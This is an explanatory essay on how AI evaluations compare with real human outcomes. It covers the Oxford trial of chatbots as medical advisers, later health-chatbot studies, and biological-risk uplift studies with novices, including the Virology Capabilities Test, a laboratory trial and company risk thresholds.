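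Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' new method detected all ten faults, but they designed it with those faults in mind, so faults chosen by someone else would be a harder test. They also applied it to six simulators, using 351 real sessions in which people built things such as apps and games with an agent. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* came closest to a reference ranking of the agents, while a different one was most faithful to the users' behaviour and goals. A developer choosing between agents may therefore need a different simulator from a developer trying to predict how customers will behave.

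## The Oxford trial of chatbots as medical advisers

ChatBench used exam questions, while Bean and colleagues gave people a more practical task: working out what might be causing a set of symptoms and how soon to get help. Many people already use chatbots this way. In a survey cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice to patients, 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

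The Oxford trial appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Its data date from 2024, so the models are now more than two years old.

### The scenarios and the scoring

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions that included the common cold, hay fever, gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. In one, a 20-year-old engineering student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. Each scenario describes the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history. Some details are irrelevant, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

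The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the internet before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Most participants worked through two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

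Participants first chose one of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. The three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on the best option, and only that option counted as correct. A participant who chose the emergency department when the doctors had chosen an ambulance therefore scored no better than one who chose self-care. The researchers also analysed whether people over- or underestimated the urgency.

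Participants then named all the medical conditions they considered relevant. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had each listed plausible conditions for every scenario, and the researchers combined their lists. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the combined list, even if it also included wrong ones. A program matched the answers to the list, allowing for misspellings. The researchers checked it against 200 answers they had scored by hand and found that it had wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two.

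### Where the right answer was lost

The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and the same questions, with no user involved. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

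The models alone averaged 94.9%. In conversation, the average fell by about 26 points, largely because users left out necessary facts. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, though in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. The 30 conversations are not enough to establish that, because the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%, and an incomplete message doesn't always lead to a mistake.

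About 34 more points were lost between the conversation and the user's answer. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, users adopted a relevant condition in only about half of the conversations that mentioned one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

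The scoring rule probably exaggerates the total drop. Each condition named is another chance to match the doctors' list, and a model answering alone can name any number of them. A user who keeps one of two suggestions may discard the right one without misunderstanding anything. But a patient also has to decide which suggestion to take seriously, so the trial measured a real difficulty.

Some users judged the advice by how it sounded, including one who wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld information and later used it to check the chatbot's suggestions. In interviews for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people tended to use such tools to gather and analyse information, but to put it together and make the final decision themselves. Improving the model's medical knowledge may not help much with that last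 step.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.45 to 2.13. The Decoder gives the control group's success rate as 47%, which is odds of 0.47/0.53, or 0.89. Dividing by 1.76 gives odds of about 0.50 for the chatbot users, or a success rate of 33% to 34%. The control group was therefore right about 1.4 times as often. Most people gave two responses, but even a correlation of 0.3 between them would widen the confidence interval only to about 1.41 to 2.19.

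### A headache that GPT-4o misjudged

One participant's scenario described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain and needs emergency treatment. The participant told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room, water and over-the-counter painkillers. It advised consulting a health professional only if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

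Another participant with the same scenario wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and asked what to do. This time GPT-4o mentioned a possible brain haemorrhage and told them to go to the emergency room.

Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, said that "very small words make very big differences". But the second message differed in more than the word "suddenly", and a model can answer the same message differently if sent it again. Sending both messages many times would show how much the wording mattered. Either way, GPT-4o could have asked the first participant how the headache began. The answer was in the scenario, and Bean argues that chatbots should ask such questions, as doctors do.

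The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a chatbot started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, the chatbot focused on a minor term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, although the participants were in the UK. Users could sometimes correct a chatbot. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, the user steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion.

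### Choosing where to go for help

Chatbots made no detectable difference to people's choice of care. Across all four groups, 43.0% of choices were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency. With 600 responses per group, the trial could have missed a difference of about five percentage points between a chatbot group and the control group.

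The models were a large part of the problem in choosing a course of action. Given the whole scenario, GPT-4o chose correctly in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. Llama 3's lead over its users was not statistically significant. Even if users had passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly, they would still have chosen wrongly in more than four cases out of ten on average. Chatbots therefore need to judge urgency better as well as communicate better with users.

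The Oxford models' average accuracy of 56.3% was also low compared with earlier research. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies in which accuracy on such decisions ranged from 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and from 47.3% to 62.4% for members of the public. The Oxford task may have been harder, since studies with fewer options or more lenient scoring would produce higher figures.

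On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but not for deciding where to seek care, which the groups did about equally well. It also had no group that relied on judgement alone.

### Two automated tests that didn't predict the results

After planning the trial, the researchers added two cheaper tests to see whether either would have predicted how users did. The first used MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions on the doctors' lists. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the results of the people who used that model.

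The models usually reached the 60% pass mark on the exam questions, but this did not guarantee that they could help users. Their exam scores were higher than the users' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons, and largely uncorrelated with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

The lack of correlation is less conclusive than the difference in level. Only six exam questions were about tinnitus and ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage. A score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which is enough to hide a relationship. With ten scenarios per model, a correlation would also have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The test shows that exam scores are a poor guide to users' success, but it can't rule out a moderate relationship.

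In the other test, GPT-4o played the patient. It received a scenario and instructions to use everyday language and keep its messages short. It then consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the two questions. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and chatbot, or 300 in all.

| | Simulated patients | Real participants using chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
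| Chose the right course of action | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients also varied much less than real people, who made different choices when given the same scenario and chatbot. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

The researchers fitted a straight line to the two sets of scores to see whether simulated results predicted real ones. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than another, real users did too. The slopes for choosing a course of action were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. The slopes for naming conditions were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation did not help identify which scenarios real people would get wrong.

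This is strong evidence against using an off-the-shelf model to simulate a patient. It is weaker evidence against simulators trained on real conversations, which the Oxford researchers didn't test and which did better in ChatBench.

### Objections to the trial

The most obvious objection to the trial is that it tested older models. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current versions of ChatGPT answer health questions much better than the one in the trial, and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions should help fill in information that users leave out. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that users will necessarily benefit. ChatBench partly supports that doubt, since GPT-4o's large lead over a smaller model shrank once people were involved.

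Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI and science at Stanford University, points out that people may ask about an invented illness differently than they would about their own. A participant can't feel where the pain is, and can't answer a question that the scenario doesn't cover. But participants had an advantage over real patients, because doctors had already put the important symptoms into words for them. Fear could make a real patient more careful or less clear. So it is hard to tell whether the invented scenarios made the chatbots look better or worse. The researchers used invented scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and recommend more realistic tests once chatbots succeed in these.

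Participants received £2.25 each, whatever they answered, so some may have accepted the first plausible suggestion. Carelessness would lower scores in all four groups, so it doesn't easily explain why the control group did better. It could, however, widen the gap between people and models working alone, since it would affect only the people. If chatting takes more effort than searching, low motivation could also lower the chatbot users' scores more than the control group's. The dropout numbers show no sign of this. Of the 101 people who left after joining a group, between 20 and 30 came from each.

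The control group could search the web, as most people without a chatbot would, so the comparison is realistic but can't show whether a chatbot is better than no help. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, asked 5,000 US adults to judge medical cases before and after searching the internet. Searching slightly improved their diagnoses and made no difference to their decisions about where to seek care. If it helped the Oxford control group just as little, chatbot users may have named conditions less accurately than they would have with no help. But many in the control group used the National Health Service's website, which may be more useful than an average search.

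Search results also rarely included AI-written summaries in 2024. A control group recruited today would probably see them often, so a new trial would partly compare one kind of AI with another.

### Studies of newer systems

For *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers recruited unpaid volunteers among users of the Fitbit health app between June 2025 and April 2026, and 13,917 of them completed a chatbot conversation about their own symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, either with the questions that medical students learn to ask or with questions the model chose.

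The researchers scored the chatbots on the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and had clinicians review 517 of those cases. A chatbot counted as right if its list of up to five possible conditions included the diagnosis. The interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. Accuracy was 77.5% with standard medical questions and 72.1% with freely chosen ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbots' lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, although the clinicians could not ask questions of their own.

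This supports Bean's advice that chatbots should ask more questions, and it avoids the objections about invented illnesses and paid participants. But the study scored the chatbot's list, not what the user concluded from it, and the Oxford users often didn't adopt the correct suggestions they were given. Everyone in the Google study used a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have done as well with a search engine. The diagnoses were also self-reported, and some were probably wrong.

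Recent models can still make it hard for users to decide what to do. *CARE-Bench* describes a May 2026 reply from ChatGPT-5.5 to a vague question about symptoms, which combined self-care advice, emergency warnings and follow-up questions in one long answer. All of it was medically relevant, but a user could draw very different conclusions about what to do. A skipped meal might explain the symptoms, while weakness on one side of the body would make them an emergency. A short question and a brief warning would therefore have been more useful.

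The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* reports a study in which versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok were wrong 80% of the time when they had limited early information about a patient, but did well once the case was more complete. Incomplete information therefore seems to be a problem for more models than the three in the Oxford trial.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it without users by entering 60 written cases in 16 variations each. The chatbot recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%. Those 64 responses came from only four cases, two of an asthma attack and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma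 accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In 128 further responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies, the chatbot never underestimated the urgency.

Two other results show effects that tests without users can detect by changing one detail at a time, but that would be hard to find in a trial where every user words the problem differently. When the researchers added a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13.3% of borderline responses, compared with 3.3% otherwise. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line message appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal test results.

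*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) is a reply to this study. Six leading models answered the same 60 cases, and 81.8% of their recommendations were acceptable. That is close to the figure for ChatGPT Health across all its responses, which works out at about 81% from Ramaswamy and colleagues' own data. The dispute is mainly about the few emergencies. The reply also found that changing only the required form of the answer, on the same naturally worded cases, raised four models' scores by 4 to 13 points compared with free text. An automated test can therefore misjudge a chatbot even when no users are involved.

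Doctors seem to benefit from recent models. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of 101 US physicians, those who could use GPT-5.4 handled difficult cases better than those limited to conventional resources. Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models hardly improved doctors' diagnoses, so the newer model may be easier to use well. But doctors know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a bad suggestion, and the Oxford participants found both hard.

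None of these studies took a single recent model and measured both its accuracy alone and the conclusions members of the public reached using it. They suggest that better interviewing can recover much of the missing information, but they do not show whether people now act on good advice.

A Chinese trial was designed to answer more of this question. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), it enrolled 6,360 members of the public between April and July 2025 and gave each one of 48 short cases. Participants first guessed unaided, which provides a comparison that the Oxford trial lacked, then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. The researchers also tested four models alone and 33 doctors. The trial excluded anyone who finished in under six minutes with DeepSeek but only those who finished in under three minutes with a search engine. This could distort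 the results, because it may have removed more of the hurried participants from the DeepSeek group.

### What it would take to test each new model

Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, compares user testing to the clinical trials that new medicines must pass (quoted in mivision, 2026). The Oxford results support part of this comparison, since neither exam questions nor simulated patients adequately predicted how users would do. But developers may replace a chatbot before a large trial of it is finished, whereas a medicine stays the same after approval.

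Smaller trials would be quicker and fairly cheap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between a new chatbot and web search, researchers would need about 170 responses per group. At the Oxford rate of £2.25 for two scenarios, paying participants would cost less than £400. Doctors would have to write new scenarios from time to time, because the Oxford ones are now public and could end up in training data.

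A trial of that size could show whether a chatbot helps people on average, but it could easily miss rare and dangerous errors. If none of 170 responses contained such an error, the true rate could still be nearly 2%. Automated tests can check thousands of cases for these errors, including cases too dangerous to test with real patients.

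## Biological risk: from benchmarks to trials with novices

The Oxford trial measured whether chatbots help people with a useful task. Biosecurity researchers run similar trials to find out whether AI could help an untrained person do harmful work, such as producing a dangerous virus. "Uplift" is their term for the difference between what people can do with a model and what they can do with the internet alone.

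A model's score on expert questions can't measure uplift. The experts who write such questions know which details matter, but a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Laboratory work also takes weeks and requires practical skill, so a novice can have good instructions and still fail. For these reasons, researchers have also tested novices who use models, first on computer-based problems and then in a real laboratory.

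### Models alone on the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions about practical problems in virology, such as finding out why an experiment failed. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 questions require images. Beam's developers used only the other 107, so published VCT scores may come from different sets of questions.

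Each question comes with several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. With four statements, a random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Experts average about 22%. A researcher who helped run a laboratory trial notes in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists in early 2025, even on questions from their own specialities. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored 58% by September 2026.

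The benchmark was more useful when models scored poorly. A model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to replace one, so companies could cite a low score as evidence that the risk was small. But a high score doesn't prove that the risk is large. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the VCT measures relevant knowledge and not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

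### Novices answering questions with a model's help

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight biology and general science benchmarks, including the VCT. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, and the researchers randomly chose which of them could use AI. Everyone could search the web, and those working with AI also had several leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

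On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Across all the benchmarks, the paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, like the one in the Oxford trial, not a ratio of accuracies. Novices without AI were roughly 5% accurate, and multiplying their odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which is about three and a half times as high. The interval corresponds to accuracies of about 12% to 27%, so even its low end is more than double the accuracy without AI.

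The effect is large, but most written answers came from the same ten people, who may not be typical. Some participants had experience testing or prompting language models, which would make them better at getting help than most novices. Even so, the best model alone usually scored higher than novices with AI, as in ChatBench and the Oxford trial. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a general test of difficult questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants found some of its questions online, so the result is less reliable.

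On one long virology design task, novices did about equally well with AI (53%) and without it (58%). Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave both groups the main scientific paper on the subject, and suspect that this spared them a search that AI would have helped with. The uplift a study finds therefore depends partly on what the control group receives.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices did physical laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. Half came from biological fields, so many knew something about the subject despite being new to the laboratory.

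The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, for the internet-only group. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than how well those filters worked.

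Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks, which together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

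Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

### How much the trial could have missed

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but AI may still have had an effect. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of between about 1.6% and 17%. The main result is therefore compatible with AI seriously hindering novices or more than doubling the number who finish.

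The trial was small for such a rare outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. About 6% succeeded in each group, so one or two people's outcomes could change the result considerably. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have needed roughly 310 people per group, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance with the same kind of test.

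Other results suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. However, attendance was measured after the groups had been formed, so the frequent attendees in the two groups may not have been comparable.

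Hong and colleagues also used a statistical model to pool the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This analysis uses more of the data than the main result, but they added it afterwards because so few people had completed the tasks. It also assumes that results on one task are informative about the others.

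On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people also completed the step with AI than without it. These results overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones too. Still, they would be surprising if AI had been a serious hindrance. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by the trial's organiser Active Site, describes a positive trend that falls short of statistical significance. The models of mid-2025 probably gave novices a small benefit and are unlikely to have given them a several-fold one.

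### Why the results differ

| Who did the work | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone | VCT score | 22% (experts) | 58% |
| Novices using mid-2025 models | VCT score | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Novices using mid-2025 models | Completed all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference in results between the two novice studies is unlikely to come from the models, because both used leading models from the same companies and the same months. The tasks, however, were very different. A VCT question states the problem and offers possible answers, but the laboratory participants received only a goal. They had to work out what to ask, judge whether the advice was right and then act on it.

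Many participants made limited use of the models. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model identify the problem. But people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone may not have helped.

Hands-on skill also mattered, and none of the benchmark questions tests it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe in text.

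But some failures that looked like poor practical skill began with bad advice. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials before starting. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct ones, yet only 12 completed the task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, checked the participants' notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several options, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt.

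Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, while 12 out of 56 is 21%, so the practical part was probably easier than it had seemed. The rest of the group might have succeeded less often than 41%, since people who planned well may also have worked more carefully. But in the conversations, the models had often given incorrect advice, and this was the only task in which fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.

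Newer models can more easily prevent failures caused by bad advice than failures caused by a lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with poorly written questions, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

### How companies combine the tests

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.

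Anthropic considers a score notable at 22.1% on the VCT, which is the expert average, and at 80% on each of two long virology tasks. Mythos 5.1 exceeded all three thresholds, with 58%, 81% and 87%. But once every new model passes easily, the VCT is little help in judging which is more dangerous. Mythos 5 led Opus 5 by 59% to 55% on an updated version of the test, but trailed it by 56% to 59% on the older version.

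Anthropic also plans to retire an automated test in which models design DNA, because a good score may not mean the design would work. The grading can accept designs that would fail biologically and reject valid approaches, much as software tests can reject working code.

Anthropic adds expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, and uplift trials with people. No fixed score triggers a trial. The company may skip trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. It may also spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary protections are already in place, as they now are for CB-1. Anthropic isn't certain that Mythos 5.1 crosses this threshold, but treats it as though it does and applies filters and access controls. This is cautious, but it also gives the company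 less reason to measure how much its models help novices.

The harder decisions now concern the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the company again decided that the model did not cross it, partly because it shared weaknesses with Mythos 5.1.

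OpenAI set out a more explicit sequence in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If a model reaches a preset warning score on an automated test, the company's internal safety advisers can request a "deep dive", which may include expert red teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI also tested in a laboratory, with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, whether GPT-5 could make an existing method more efficient. An experiment like this can show whether a model's ideas work, but not whether a novice could use them.

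Tests with people don't always measure uplift either. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, lists two uplift trials. But for Mythos 5.1, the human tests that Anthropic describes in detail rely on ratings, and it mentions no comparison group that worked without AI. In one of these tests, biologists worked with specialists in language models on a plan to protect crops from an engineered disease. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

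Such impressions are weak evidence of uplift. In the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it helped. Participants in the crop exercise also had no chance to try the task without the model.

Another problem, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that it is unclear what result would have put the newest model over the CB-2 threshold. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If a company decided beforehand which scores would change its conclusion, outsiders could check whether it had followed its own rule.

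### Results that arrive after the next model

The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the AI group's results combine several generations of models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* appeared in November 2026, more than a year after the trial ended.

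Preparing and running this trial took four people more than a year, but companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Cost was a smaller obstacle than time. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Adding a model also costs little once the participants are in place.

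The METR post therefore proposes a large trial about every six months, covering several models at once. Companies would still run automated tests on every release, and would use the trials to check how the scores relate to what people can do with a model's help. It would take several trials to show whether uplift in the laboratory rises with benchmark scores, because each trial covers only one generation of models.

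Researchers can also partly update old trials at low cost by giving the participants' questions to a newer model and checking whether its advice has improved. This doesn't show whether the participants would have understood the advice or carried it out correctly.

A six-month gap is acceptable only if the company can act on a bad trial result. It can strengthen the filters on a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. The METR post therefore limits the proposal to reasonably reversible releases and advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them.
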